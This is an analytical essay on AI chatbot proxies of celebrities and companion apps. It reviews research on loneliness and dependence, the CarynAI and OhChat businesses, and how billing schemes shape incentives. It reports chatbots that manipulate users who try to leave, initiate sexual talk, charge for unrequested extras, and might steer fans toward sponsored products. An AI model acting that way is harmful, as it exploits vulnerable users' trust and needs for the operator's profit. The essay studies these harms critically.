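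The randomised parts of the trial gave less alarming results. With the same daily time, people who used a voice were a little less dependent than people who typed, by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one, although these advantages faded with longer use. Personal topics led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic, but to slightly more loneliness. These results do not show that a voice proxy is safer than a text one, because neither voice in the trial was that of someone the participants loved.

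In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, a much longer follow-up than in any trial. Those who had talked to chatbots most intensively at the start were still doing so, and they now used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

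In one group of users, as feared, more involvement with chatbots went with less social contact, which in turn went with lower well-being, but the effect was small. Each additional standard deviation of involvement was associated, through reduced contact, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured involvement and contact at the same time, so some users may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, so their well-being at that point is unknown.

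Taking AI away gives clearer evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

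Most of these participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A business adviser's proxy could therefore reduce contact with other people as much as a romantic proxy, by answering questions a user would otherwise have asked a colleague. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from abstaining, but the benefit did not depend on how much time they spent on it each day.

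Participants in the trial knew whether they were abstaining, so their beliefs about AI may have influenced their reports. They had also all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people who most needed it may have declined to take part.

### Why short studies find less loneliness

Several experiments have found that companion chatbots make people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes of one activity.

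| Activity for 15 minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Both effects were small by the usual standards (0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations), the groups had only about 50 people each, and the change after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. In a longer experiment by the same team, 314 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it reduced their loneliness throughout. The researchers attributed the benefit mainly to feeling heard, which a fan would presumably value even more from a favourite singer.

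A three-week trial found no sign that using a companion chatbot becomes a habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares people who chatted with Replika to people who played word games. De Freitas's 2026 paper describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

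These results and the gloomier ones can both be true. The 15-minute experiments measured how lonely people felt at that moment, and compared chatting with watching videos or sitting alone. For someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, a proxy is an improvement. But over a year, the same person might otherwise have called a friend or joined a choir.

Novelty also inflates the benefits measured in short studies. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the warm chatbots had made no difference to emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional topics were slightly worse off than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

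The loss of human contact builds up over time. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the gaps between the groups in daily social interactions and in time spent socialising both widened over the two weeks. A fan who has quarrelled with a friend may feel better after telling a singer's proxy about it, and a study that ended that evening would record an improvement. If she does this after every quarrel and never calls the friend, she could be lonelier a year later even if no single conversation harmed her.

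The participants also differ. Experimenters assign a chatbot to people who may have little interest in one, while surveys of companion users reach people who sought one out, often because something was already wrong in their lives.

### How far this applies to fans

Companion studies could underestimate the risk to fans. Participants in the randomised trials had no feelings about the chatbot at first and had a few weeks to form some, whereas a fan is already attached to the singer before talking to the proxy. The singer's new songs, interviews and posts also remind the fan of the proxy every day, at no cost to the operator.

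A fan may also feel responsible for the person behind the proxy. Scientific American reports that some Replika users felt guilty because they could not meet the app's requests for attention. If a singer's proxy writes that she is lonely on tour tonight, a fan might stay up to comfort her, believing that the singer is really suffering.

For several reasons, fans may depend less on proxies than on companion apps. Replika users can choose their companion's appearance, personality and relationship to them, whereas a singer's proxy has to resemble the singer, who may not be the partner the fan would have designed. Many fans will try a proxy for fun or ask it one question. Fans can also compare the proxy's replies with the singer's interviews, notice mistakes and discuss them with other fans, which makes it harder for the proxy to become their whole picture of her.

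The companion studies probably exaggerate the risk for the average fan, because their participants talked to a chatbot daily or had sought one out. They may well understate it for the small group of devoted fans who would talk to the proxy every night. The operator would find it difficult to see harm to this group in average figures, and a survey of all fans could show that most are fine while missing the few who are not.

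### Who is most at risk

Lonely people are a concern because they have less to fall back on, although loneliness doesn't reliably make people more attached to media figures. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study which found that people with smaller offline networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that such use went with lower well-being. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations slightly reduced socialising among people who already socialised little.

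Adolescents are among the keenest users but are missing from the trials. In a nationally representative survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Yet Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40. In that trial, older participants became slightly more dependent than younger ones. The case for special concern about teenagers therefore rests on Bhat's argument that adolescents are still learning what to expect from a relationship, and on individual tragedies, rather than on experiments. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI bot, and his mother sued the company. One case can't show how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, but it does show why nobody wants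 to experiment on teenagers to find out.

People who attach easily may also be vulnerable. Fang and colleagues found that participants who tended more strongly to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the month. Those who had used companion chatbots before, and those who trusted ChatGPT more, were more dependent by the end. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory. They matter for proxies because fans already trust the public figure. Fans near the top of the Celebrity Attitude Scale, who already think of the celebrity as their soulmate, are probably the ones to worry about most.

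Operators can at least see heavy use. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes how Luke Whiting and Max Ockner built several AI personas for Instagram in autumn 2024 using Anthropic's model Claude, including a maths tutor, a parenting expert and a financial adviser. Users could chat with them in direct messages for free up to a point, after which the bot asked for a few dollars. Most attracted little interest, but a tarot reader did better.

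Whiting and Ockner had meant to entertain people. As thousands of messages came in, they found that a significant number of users were in distress. Some were close to homelessness and others wrote about harming themselves. A small group talked to the bot incessantly. The founders decided to shut it down.

Whiting and Ockner's bots did not represent real people, and the account is their own. But it shows what an operator can learn just by reading the conversations. The public figure usually can't do this. A singer whose company runs private chats for her, for example, may never see them. Whiting and Ockner also had little to lose, since their project was small and had no venture capital.

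### How people react to losing a companion

People grieve for media figures they have never met. In a 2004 survey on parasocial break-ups, the communication researcher Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults to imagine that their favourite television character had gone off the air. They expected to react much as people do when a real relationship ends, though the survey could not show whether they would. Those with stronger bonds to the character expected to suffer more, as did those with an anxious attachment style, who want closeness and fear rejection.

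In a 2006 study of an actual ending, Keren Eyal and Cohen questioned 279 students after the last episode of the sitcom *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with a favourite character was the best predictor of distress, and lonelier students were also more upset. However, a television series ends for everyone on the same night, and viewers know the date in advance and can rewatch old episodes.

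Companion chatbots have ended or changed much more abruptly. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted with users for months began replying, "let's change the subject".

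De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit around that date. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts stayed unusually high for nearly a month. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different update. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company let longstanding users restore their old companions.

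The researchers attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, users' sense that the companion had become someone else even though it kept its name and the app still worked. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. All the participants came from Replika's own online communities, so they were more devoted than most users.

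Do and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the industry. They collected 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a platform closed, changed or restricted a companion, and analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. Software classified each post by whether it expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%, although the range of uncertainty for the last estimate included no change. The rise in stress then faded.

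Posts expressing suicidal thoughts or loneliness rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy. Posts expressing loneliness also rose more when the company gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations. The company offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases. These figures describe what people wrote in forums, not their clinical condition, and the researchers mostly selected changes that had already caused complaints.

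Advance warning seems to reduce people's sense of loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who knew that an immersive AI conversation was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, and some users said goodbye or tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University collected accounts from 58 Soulmate users and still found deep grief. They told her that they knew the chatbot was not a person but that their feelings were real.

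### When the proxy and the person part ways

A Replika companion exists only in the app, so it disappears if the app shuts down. A proxy can shut down while the person it represents is still alive, or keep running after that person dies, and researchers have hardly studied how either affects fans.

A proxy service may close while the public figure stays in view, as happened when CarynAI went offline. A fan who had a private message from a singer's proxy every night would then see the singer post cheerfully to millions of people and write nothing to her. Replika's users felt rejected when their companion changed the subject, and this fan could easily feel rejected by a real woman who doesn't know the conversations took place. The fan might direct her anger or pleas at the singer, even though the operator made the decision. But she still has the songs and the other fans, as she did before the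 proxy existed, which may make the loss easier to bear than Soulmate's closure was. No study has tested which of these reactions is more common.

A proxy can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its users. Character.AI removed copyrighted characters after intellectual property claims but kept the rest of the platform running. A public figure who withdraws consent or changes management could end a proxy just as quickly.

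A proxy can stay the same after the person it imitates has changed. A singer may marry, leave her band or come to regret the opinions she held at 22, while her proxy continues to speak from an archive of old interviews. Fans who dislike how she has changed can keep talking to the earlier version. Repeats have always let viewers return to television characters as they were, but a proxy can also reassure a fan that nothing has changed.

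A scandal makes the gap more serious. Suppose the singer admits to having abused a partner. Many fans would choose to end their attachment to her, in a parasocial break-up. Her proxy would still greet them warmly and might deny the story or explain it away in her voice. The operator could shut the proxy down at once, causing dependent fans an abrupt loss, or keep it running and in effect let it defend her.

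If the singer dies, the proxy can go on answering. Some fans may find this comforting, as people do with old recordings. But unlike a recording, the proxy can ask how the funeral made them feel, and a fan who depends on its nightly replies has little reason to accept that the relationship has ended. The singer can no longer correct the proxy or ask for it to stop. The company that runs it may later close it for lack of money, as happened to several of the services that Do and colleagues studied, and the fan would then lose the singer a second time.

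## How the conversation is sold

A proxy costs its operator more the longer a fan talks, because a computer has to generate each reply and, in a voice chat, the speech. To cover this, operators charge by the minute, sell subscriptions, sell extras such as pictures during the conversation, or advertise. A fan who talks for three hours a night may be an operator's most profitable customer if it charges by the minute, but its least profitable if it sells subscriptions.

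### What each way of charging rewards

An operator who charges by the minute makes more profit the longer a fan talks, as long as the price of a minute is higher than the cost of running the proxy for that minute. An operator who charges a flat monthly subscription makes less profit the longer the fan talks, because the running cost rises while the fee stays the same.

Suppose a fan talks for 20 minutes a day, or 600 minutes a month, and each minute costs the operator one cent. If the operator charges $1 a minute, it earns $594 a month from her, and another hour of talk would add $59.40. If it charges $30 a month instead, it earns $24, and another hour would cost it 60 cents.

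An operator who sells subscriptions still wants the fan to stay subscribed. If she has a chance q of cancelling each month, she stays for 1/q months on average, and the operator earns (s − cm)/q from her in total. With a one in five chance of cancelling, the fan above stays for five months on average and brings in $120. If she talked twice as much, the operator would earn $18 a month from her instead of $24. But if the longer conversations also halved her chance of cancelling, she would stay for ten months on average and bring in $180. Long conversations can therefore earn the operator more under a subscription, but only if they make the fan less likely to leave.

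Selling paid extras gives the operator a reason to time its offers. If a picture sells for $5 and costs almost nothing to generate, one sale covers more than eight hours of chat at a cent a minute, so the operator can afford a long conversation if it ends in a purchase. A fan is probably most likely to buy when she feels close to the public figure or badly needs comfort.

A proxy funded by advertising makes more money when fans talk for longer, because they see more advertisements, and when they trust it, because they are more likely to buy what it recommends. Fans pay nothing to talk, so they may not think of the conversation as commercial. Meta's Instagram proxies fit this model, since creators could give them links to share. On Weibo, fans who got an AI reply also commented more on the influencer's sponsored posts.

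| Way of charging | What the operator earns from one fan in a month | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| Per minute | (p − c)m | Longer conversations |
| Flat subscription | s − cm | More months subscribed, with little talk in each |
| Paid extras | Sales of extras, minus cm | Offers at moments when the fan wants to buy |
| Advertising | Advertising income and commissions, minus cm | More time, and more trust in what the proxy recommends |

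The formulas show what is profitable, but operators don't always follow them. A creator may care more about her reputation than about another hour's revenue, and many operators combine two or more of these methods.

### CarynAI, from launch to shutdown

The best-documented case of per-minute billing is CarynAI, a voice chatbot that played the influencer Caryn Marjorie as the user's girlfriend. Marjorie, who was 23 and had 1.8 million Snapchat followers, almost all of them men, launched it in May 2023. *An influencer's AI clone will be your girlfriend for $1 a minute* (Lorenz, 2023) reports that she already spent about five hours a day in a Telegram group that fans paid to join, and could not answer everyone. A start-up called Forever Voices built the chatbot from 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos and OpenAI's GPT-4. Marjorie said she wanted to "cure loneliness" among her fans.

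*A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI's technology* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that CarynAI took in $71,610 in its first week of testing, according to an income statement that Marjorie's business manager showed to Fortune. At $1 a minute, $70,000 pays for about 1,167 hours of talk. A week has 168 hours, so on average about seven fans were talking to CarynAI at any moment. If Marjorie had talked to fans herself, one at a time and at the same price, she could have earned at most $10,080 that week, even without sleeping.

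Sternlicht (2023) reported in *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users* that the income came from about 1,000 users. They spent an average of $72 each, or about ten minutes a day, but some talked for several hours a day. A user talking two hours a day would have paid $840 that week, and about 85 such users would have accounted for all the revenue. Forever Voices never published how the spending was distributed, so it isn't clear whether CarynAI earned its money from many casual users or a few heavy ones.

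The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands chatted with this AI 'virtual girlfriend.' Then things got even weirder* quotes Marjorie as saying she had seen fans "spend thousands of dollars in a matter of days". At $1 a minute, $2,000 pays for more than 33 hours. Unless those fans had bought credit in advance, they were talking to CarynAI for most of their waking hours. One fan, encouraged by the bot, covered a wall with photographs of Marjorie.

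Marjorie also hoped to earn $5 million a month from 20,000 regular subscribers, about one in 90 of her Snapchat followers. Each would have to spend $250 a month, which buys more than four hours of conversation. A typical subscriber would therefore have to talk for about as long as the average user did in the first week.

#### Limits on use

CarynAI began to wind down a conversation after about an hour and encouraged the user to come back later. It had no hard limit, and Marjorie's manager told Lorenz that some users still talked for hours a day. A user who talked for two hours a day would pay $3,600 a month. John Meyer, who ran Forever Voices, told Sternlicht that at that level the company "might" begin to train the AI to slow down a little.

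Under this formula, a firm limit was unattractive because each hour of talk it prevented would have lost the company up to $60 in revenue, minus the cost of running the bot. That cost is unknown. Lewis (2023) reports Marjorie's claim that the price reflected the cost of keeping the AI running and supporting the people involved, but the claim doesn't separate computing costs from the income of those people.

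After the launch attracted worldwide attention, use rose by 2,000% and about 8,000 people paid for ten minutes or more within 48 hours, according to Marjorie's manager. CarynAI stopped taking new customers, then admitted 500 a day. Marjorie told the Los Angeles Times that the cap was a response to fans' heavy spending. The cap would have reduced the load on the system, and perhaps the number of people who went on to spend thousands of dollars, but it did not limit spending by customers who were already doing so.

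#### The sexual conversations

Marjorie told Sternlicht that the bot did not respond to sexual advances. When Sternlicht tried it, it readily described sex with her, although it didn't raise the subject first. Marjorie and Forever Voices then said that the bot was far more sexual than they had expected. Sternlicht was not sure whether to believe them, since many customers of a virtual girlfriend would obviously want sexual talk. Later, two academics writing in The Conversation found that CarynAI also started sexual conversations.

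Nobody has shown that Forever Voices designed the bot to do this. The girlfriend persona, the general model and the users' own messages could all have contributed. But users paid by the minute, so sexual conversations that kept them talking made money whether or not anyone had planned them, and a stricter bot might have cut paid conversations short. Amy Webb, who runs the consulting firm Future Today Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that she expected a system that earned more the longer people stayed to encourage behaviour we would not want in the real world, such as listening passively while a user described disturbing fantasies.

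#### The end

The service stopped working on 23 October 2023, shortly after police arrested Meyer, whom they accused of trying to set fire to his own apartment. His personal crisis cut off fans who had paid for what they were told was a girlfriend, and 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* describes them as distraught. Marjorie said the loss had caused "an uproar within my community", wished Meyer well in recovering from a mental health crisis and ended her relationship with his company.

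Marjorie then sold the rights to her digital version to BanterAI, a start-up that offered AI phone calls with influencers. The new CarynAI was meant to be friendly and funny rather than romantic, according to The Conversation. Users were still sexually aggressive towards it, and the bot still went along with them. Its replies to people who wanted "a really dark fantasy" disturbed her most. She shut it down in early 2024, less than eight months after the launch, because she felt she had lost control of it. Forever Voices had kept its own version running without her. She now warns other influencers about the technology.

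The second version helps in judging the role of price because the same problem returned under a different operator and with a milder persona. Per-minute billing may have made the problem profitable, but some of the demand came from users, and a general model would give them what they asked for.

Marjorie also sold her own attention. Within weeks of CarynAI's launch she joined Fanfix, a platform where fans paid at least $5 to send her a message, the same price as five minutes with the bot. Fanfix said she was earning $10,000 a day. If all of it came from messages at the minimum price, she would have received 2,000 a day, and reading and answering each in 30 seconds would have taken nearly 17 hours. Fans must have paid more than the minimum or received very little of her time. Either way, they were willing to pay more for the person than for the bot, which fits the ATEEZ fans' anger at getting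 AI calls.

### Subscriptions to a digital twin

By 2026 the most visible sellers of romantic and sexual proxies charged by the month. OhChat, which opened in October 2024, makes "digital twins" of performers and celebrities for adults. Its chief executive, Nic Young, describes it as a "lovechild between OnlyFans and OpenAI". Kemp's *'She never sleeps'* gives its prices in June 2025.

| Monthly price | What the fan gets |
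|---|---|
| $4.99 | Unlimited text messages |
| $9.99 | A limited number of voice notes and images |
| $29.99 | Unlimited "VIP" interaction |

The $4.99 monthly price of OhChat's cheapest plan would have bought less than five minutes on CarynAI. OhChat keeps 20% of the revenue and gives the creator the rest, so it earns about $1 a month from a fan on that plan. If it pays the running costs out of its share, it loses money on a fan who texts for an hour every night unless he costs less than about three cents an hour to serve. On the top plan the limit is 20 cents an hour. On either plan, OhChat's most profitable customer would be someone who subscribes for years and seldom writes.

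OhChat needs fans to come back, but it gains nothing directly from a longer conversation. This complicates a common criticism. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Kemp that such platforms profit from engagement, so they optimise the AI to keep users coming back and spending more time and money. For OhChat, the limit on the middle plan matters more than the length of a conversation. A fan who reaches it while exchanging voice notes with a favourite performer doesn't want to stop, which gives him a reason to triple what he pays.

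The flat price also limits the financial harm. If OhChat sells nothing beyond these plans, one twin costs a fan at most $360 a year, which CarynAI's users could spend in six hours. A fan may be just as dependent on a twin as on CarynAI, but he is much less likely to run up a ruinous bill.

OhChat had 20 creators and 200,000 users in June 2025. According to LLMBase's summary of figures the company gave to *Wired*, it had 250 creators by 2026, 90% of them women. Most of the 200,000 users in 2025 were probably trying the service for free or had stopped paying. If all of them had been on the cheapest plan, the 20 creators would have earned an average of nearly $40,000 a month each, but Young said only that some were earning thousands.

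To make an AI twin on OhChat, a creator supplies 30 images and talks to a bot for half an hour. She chooses one of four levels of explicitness and signs an agreement on what her twin may do. Katie Price, a former British glamour model, chose the second level, which allows sexual chat and topless images but not full nudity. The fourth level allows the twin to take part in sexual scenarios. OhChat says that creators can delete their twins whenever they like, which protects the creator but not a fan who has come to depend on the twin.

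Lily Phillips, a British adult performer known for sexual stunts, launched her OhChat twin in October 2026. TMZ's *Porn Star Lily Phillips Plans to 'Sleep' with 10K Men* (2026) gives the price as $9.99 and reports that "Lily A.I." copies her voice and appearance and offers texts, voice messages, pictures, videos and live video calls. The launch came with a plan to "sleep with" 10,000 men in 24 hours. If each paid $9.99, the stunt would bring in $99,900, more than CarynAI earned in its first week, no matter how long the men stayed. Because Phillips's twin needs many buyers, while CarynAI charged by the minute, it makes sense to advertise the twin with a target number of men.

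Other performers have made similar deals. Jenna Jameson, a former adult film star, joined OhChat in May 2026, and the television personality Brandi Glanville joined a different site that September, according to TMZ's *Brandi Glanville Joins A.I. Girlfriend Site* (2026). An earlier competitor, Clona.AI, charged users $30 a month to talk to AI versions of adult stars, according to TweakTown's *Riley Reid launches sexting AI chatbot platform for getting intimate with creators*.

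#### Experts and idols

An expert's proxy raises a different problem, because many of its users have a question that a good answer would settle. If Lennybot charged CarynAI's rate, its 100 conversations a day would bring in $500 at five minutes each but only $200 at two minutes each, so per-minute billing would penalise the expert for concise answers. A subscription removes that penalty, but a founder who gets the advice she needs in the first month has no reason to pay for a second, unless she starts consulting the proxy about everything, as she might a coach. Free proxies that promote an expert's books or courses avoid both problems, but they create an incentive to recommend those products.

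Even without AI, the Korean pop industry sells something that feels like private conversation. On the app Bubble, fans pay a monthly subscription for messages from an idol. The idol writes one message, which appears on every subscriber's phone as if in a private chat, with the fan's nickname wherever the idol has left a place for it. Fans can write back, but the idol sees everyone's replies in a stream and can't hold a conversation with each fan.

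The idol writes Bubble messages for subscribers in general, whereas a proxy answers the individual fan in words the idol did not write. Each new Bubble subscriber adds almost no work for the idol, and a fan can't get more messages by staying up all night. The operator therefore has no reason to keep a fan on the app longer, although it does need the idol to write often enough that fans don't cancel. A Bubble subscriber can receive only as much as the idol is willing to write, and a proxy has no such limit.

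### Sales in the middle of a conversation

Paid extras link a fan's feelings most closely to the seller's income, and they are well established among companion apps. Candy AI, whose characters are invented, sells unlimited text chat with an allowance of 100 tokens a month for images, voice and video. AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Candy AI Review 2026* (2026) describes a test in November 2026 in which the character sent an unrequested photo that cost two tokens and a 15-second video that cost 24. By default, the app charged for both without asking for confirmation. One session used a quarter of the month's allowance. The review site earns money when readers sign up to Candy AI and ranks it first, so it had no reason to invent the complaint.

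An unexpected photo from a companion looks like affection to a user, and it would seem even more affectionate from the proxy of a singer he had followed for years. He can't easily tell whether the proxy sent it because it suited the conversation or because it was time to sell him something.

The small company chatty sells AI reply software to creators. It charges partly by workload and partly by taking a share of the income from tips, custom content and paid videos that the software helps to sell. Its website promises software that sounds like the creator and can "sell like your best closer". The company trains the software on the creator's most successful sales chats and gives it a memory of each fan and rules about prices. It presents the sales share as an advantage because it earns more only when the creator does, but this reasoning leaves out the fan's interests. The notes that let a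 proxy ask how a fan's half marathon went could also record when he last paid for something, and how much.

Agencies that use paid chatters already sort fans this way. OFMBank Wiki's *Sales & Chatting*, an anonymous guide for such agencies, recommends dividing fans into four groups by how much they spend, with different content, prices and frequency of contact for each. The groups pay different prices for the same clip, and the fans don't know it. Fans who subscribed less than 30 days ago get a separate introductory sequence. A script then leads fans from a cheap first purchase to more expensive and explicit ones. One anonymous guide isn't enough to establish how common this is, and its advice is for human sellers. But software could apply the same rules to each fan individually and set his price based on everything he has written.

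Free conversations can lead to a sale too. Platformer reported that when the free messages from Whiting and Ockner's Instagram bots ran out, the bot itself sent the payment link. The request for money therefore came from the character the user had been confiding in, and leaving meant abandoning the conversation midway.

### When the fan tries to leave

These incentives are visible when users try to end a conversation. Most of the companion apps in the audit that De Freitas cites tried to keep users from leaving. When De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in experiments, people stayed longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

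An operator who charges by the minute earns money from the extra minutes immediately, while the effect of annoying the customer comes later. For an operator who sells subscriptions, both effects are bad, since the extra minutes cost money and an annoyed customer may cancel. Yet many companion apps sell subscriptions. They may make up the difference with paid extras, or judge themselves by time spent because investors do. Nobody may have chosen the tactic at all. A language model that has learned from romantic fiction to play a devoted lover may beg the user to stay because fictional lovers do.

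A proxy of a real person would find it easier to keep a fan talking than an invented character would. "Don't go yet" is a stronger plea from a singer the fan has loved for ten years than from a character he designed last week. But the singer has a reputation to lose, and a fan who felt used might blame her. How much that restrains operators probably depends on whether she finds out what her proxy is saying.

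### Whether it is a fair sale

Sellers and performers defend these products by saying that adults know what they are buying. Phillips told TMZ's source that a digital twin offers another experience "as long as people understand what they're interacting with". LADbible's *OnlyFans star Lily Phillips considers launching AI version of herself for supporters* repeats what she had told *The Guardian* a year earlier, that fans would know it was AI and might like to see it do things she physically couldn't. Us Weekly's *Jenna Jameson Introduces 'Real and Fun' AI Digital Twin* quotes Jameson saying hers can give fans companionship, confidence, entertainment or "a sense of being heard". People pay for novels, massages and pornography for similar reasons, and few of us think a lonely customer makes those sales unfair.

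Some fans may have no better option. Stacy Torres, who studies social isolation at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Sun Journal that an adult performer's chatbot could help people who have given up on healthy in-person conversation, though she also had worries about it. In the experiments on loneliness, 15 minutes with a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, which partly supports her view.

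Performers benefit as well. Marjorie said she received 100,000 to 500,000 Snapchat messages a day and felt bad about not answering fans. Price told Kemp that her twin made her feel empowered. Erika Amore, another performer with an OhChat twin, explains in Polyester's *OnlyFans Twins* that creators limit what the twin can say and show so that it doesn't give away more than they want. A twin can also receive abuse that would otherwise reach a woman's inbox. CarynAI's users wrote things that Marjorie found too frightening to discuss, and it was better that they wrote them to software than to her.

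She was still exposed to the abuse, because she read many of the logs and saw her own likeness playing along. The launch also brought death threats from people outraged by the idea of an AI girlfriend, and she left her home and hired guards. A proxy may reduce the abuse a performer gets from her fans while exposing her to new abuse from other people.

The claim that customers know what they are buying is also weaker than it looks. Marjorie said that her fans felt they were finally getting to know her, though they were "fully aware that it's an AI". But when Sternlicht asked CarynAI about its family and birthday, it answered that it had no "factual biography". Fans who thought they were getting to know Marjorie were mistaken about what they were paying for, and an AI label would not have corrected them. Young told Kemp that OhChat is clear about the AI from the start, but that it "isn't in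 the users' interest to be reminded overtly". He may be right that constant reminders spoil the experience, though one would expect a seller to think so.

Critics make the more specific charge that the price rises with the buyer's need. Under per-minute billing the rate stays the same, but the bill grows for as long as a lonely fan can't bring himself to hang up. That alone doesn't make the sale unfair, since hungry people also spend more on food. But food ends hunger, and if a proxy relieved loneliness in the same way, its heaviest users would gradually need it less. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests the opposite for the minority who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A customer like that pays more each month for something he enjoys less, and an operator who looked only at revenue would count him as a success.

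The accusation is more literally true when sellers base prices on a fan's past spending, because they charge more for the same clip if a fan has shown he will pay. Past spending reflects wealth as well as need, so an agency may mostly be charging rich fans more. But the agency has no reason to separate rich fans from desperate ones, and a proxy that reads every message could identify the desperate ones.

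On balance, the defence is strongest for a flat, modest subscription without extras, where an adult knows the whole cost in advance and the seller earns no more if the fan stays up all night talking. It is weakest where the proxy sells things during the conversation or the operator charges by the minute. The operator's choice of method affects the risk to fans but not the performer's right to sell her likeness.

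### The spending records that would settle it

Both sides are arguing about facts that operators already have. The simplest is how spending is distributed among a proxy's users. If the top tenth account for a fifth of the revenue, the operator is selling entertainment to a broad audience. If they account for nine tenths, the business depends on a small group, and it matters a great deal whether those people are wealthy enthusiasts or people in trouble.

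By tracking purchases over time, an operator can see whether a typical fan's spending levels off, as it would for a novelty or a pleasure that satisfies, or keeps rising. It can also check whether fans buy more in the hour after they write about a bereavement, a break-up or sleeplessness. If they do, the extras are selling to people in distress, even if nobody wrote an instruction to target them.

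The most convincing test would be an experiment in which an operator offered a random half of its users a free option to set a monthly spending limit. If the heaviest spenders eagerly set a limit and kept to it, that would suggest that many had been spending more than they wanted to. If they ignored the offer, the claim that they are knowing customers would be much more plausible. A few months later, researchers could ask users in both halves about their friendships and debts.

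Few people outside the companies can see any of this. Payment processors know how much each customer spent but not what he talked about. Marjorie's manager gave Fortune a total for the first week, then declined to share updated figures with Sternlicht, saying only that the next 48 hours had brought in a six-figure sum. At launch, Marjorie said that encryption kept her from reading conversations unless users shared them, so she could not say how many were sexual. Researchers could learn some of this without the operators by asking fans for their bank statements and copies of their chats, but the fans who had spent the most would probably be the least willing to share them.

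## Whose interests the proxy serves

A fan who talks to a proxy deals with several parties at once. The operator runs the software, the public figure lends her name or has it used without her consent, and a sponsor may pay for product mentions. Their interests differ from the fan's and from one another's, and these differences show up even when the fan asks an ordinary shopping question.

### One question, four interests

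Suppose a fan asks the fitness creator's proxy which heart-rate monitor to buy, a chest strap for $60 or a sports watch for $350. The fan trains at home three times a week and only wants to know whether she is reaching her heart-rate targets. The watch's maker pays a $35 commission on each sale through the proxy, which the creator and the operator share, while the strap's maker pays no commission.

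| Party | Wants | Controls | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | A monitor that suits her, at a fair price | Her questions, her money and whether she stays | Her own needs, but not the proxy's instructions or the commission |
| Creator | Income, fewer messages to answer, a good name | Anything from every setting to nothing | Her real opinion of both products, but rarely what the proxy told this fan |
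| Operator | Revenue, and fans who come back | The model, the search, the final instructions and the records | The instructions, the commission and everything the fan has written |
| Sponsor | Sales of the watch | The payment and its conditions | What it paid and how many watches it sold |

Suppose a fan asks an athlete's proxy whether to buy a chest strap or a sponsor's watch to measure her pulse. A proxy that served only the fan would recommend the strap, and might add that she could count her pulse with two fingers for free. If it served the sponsor, it would recommend the watch, praise its sleep tracking and leave out that chest straps usually measure the pulse better during intervals. The operator also gains from the commission, but if it charges by the minute, it gains from longer conversations too, so the proxy might ask about the fan's sleep and her next race and suggest talking it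 over tomorrow.

The creator earns more commission if the fan buys the watch, but recommending the strap is better for her reputation, because a fan who has spent $290 more than she needed to will blame the creator rather than a software company she has never heard of. The creator might well recommend the strap to a friend but the watch to her followers, and the proxy has learned from what she tells her followers.

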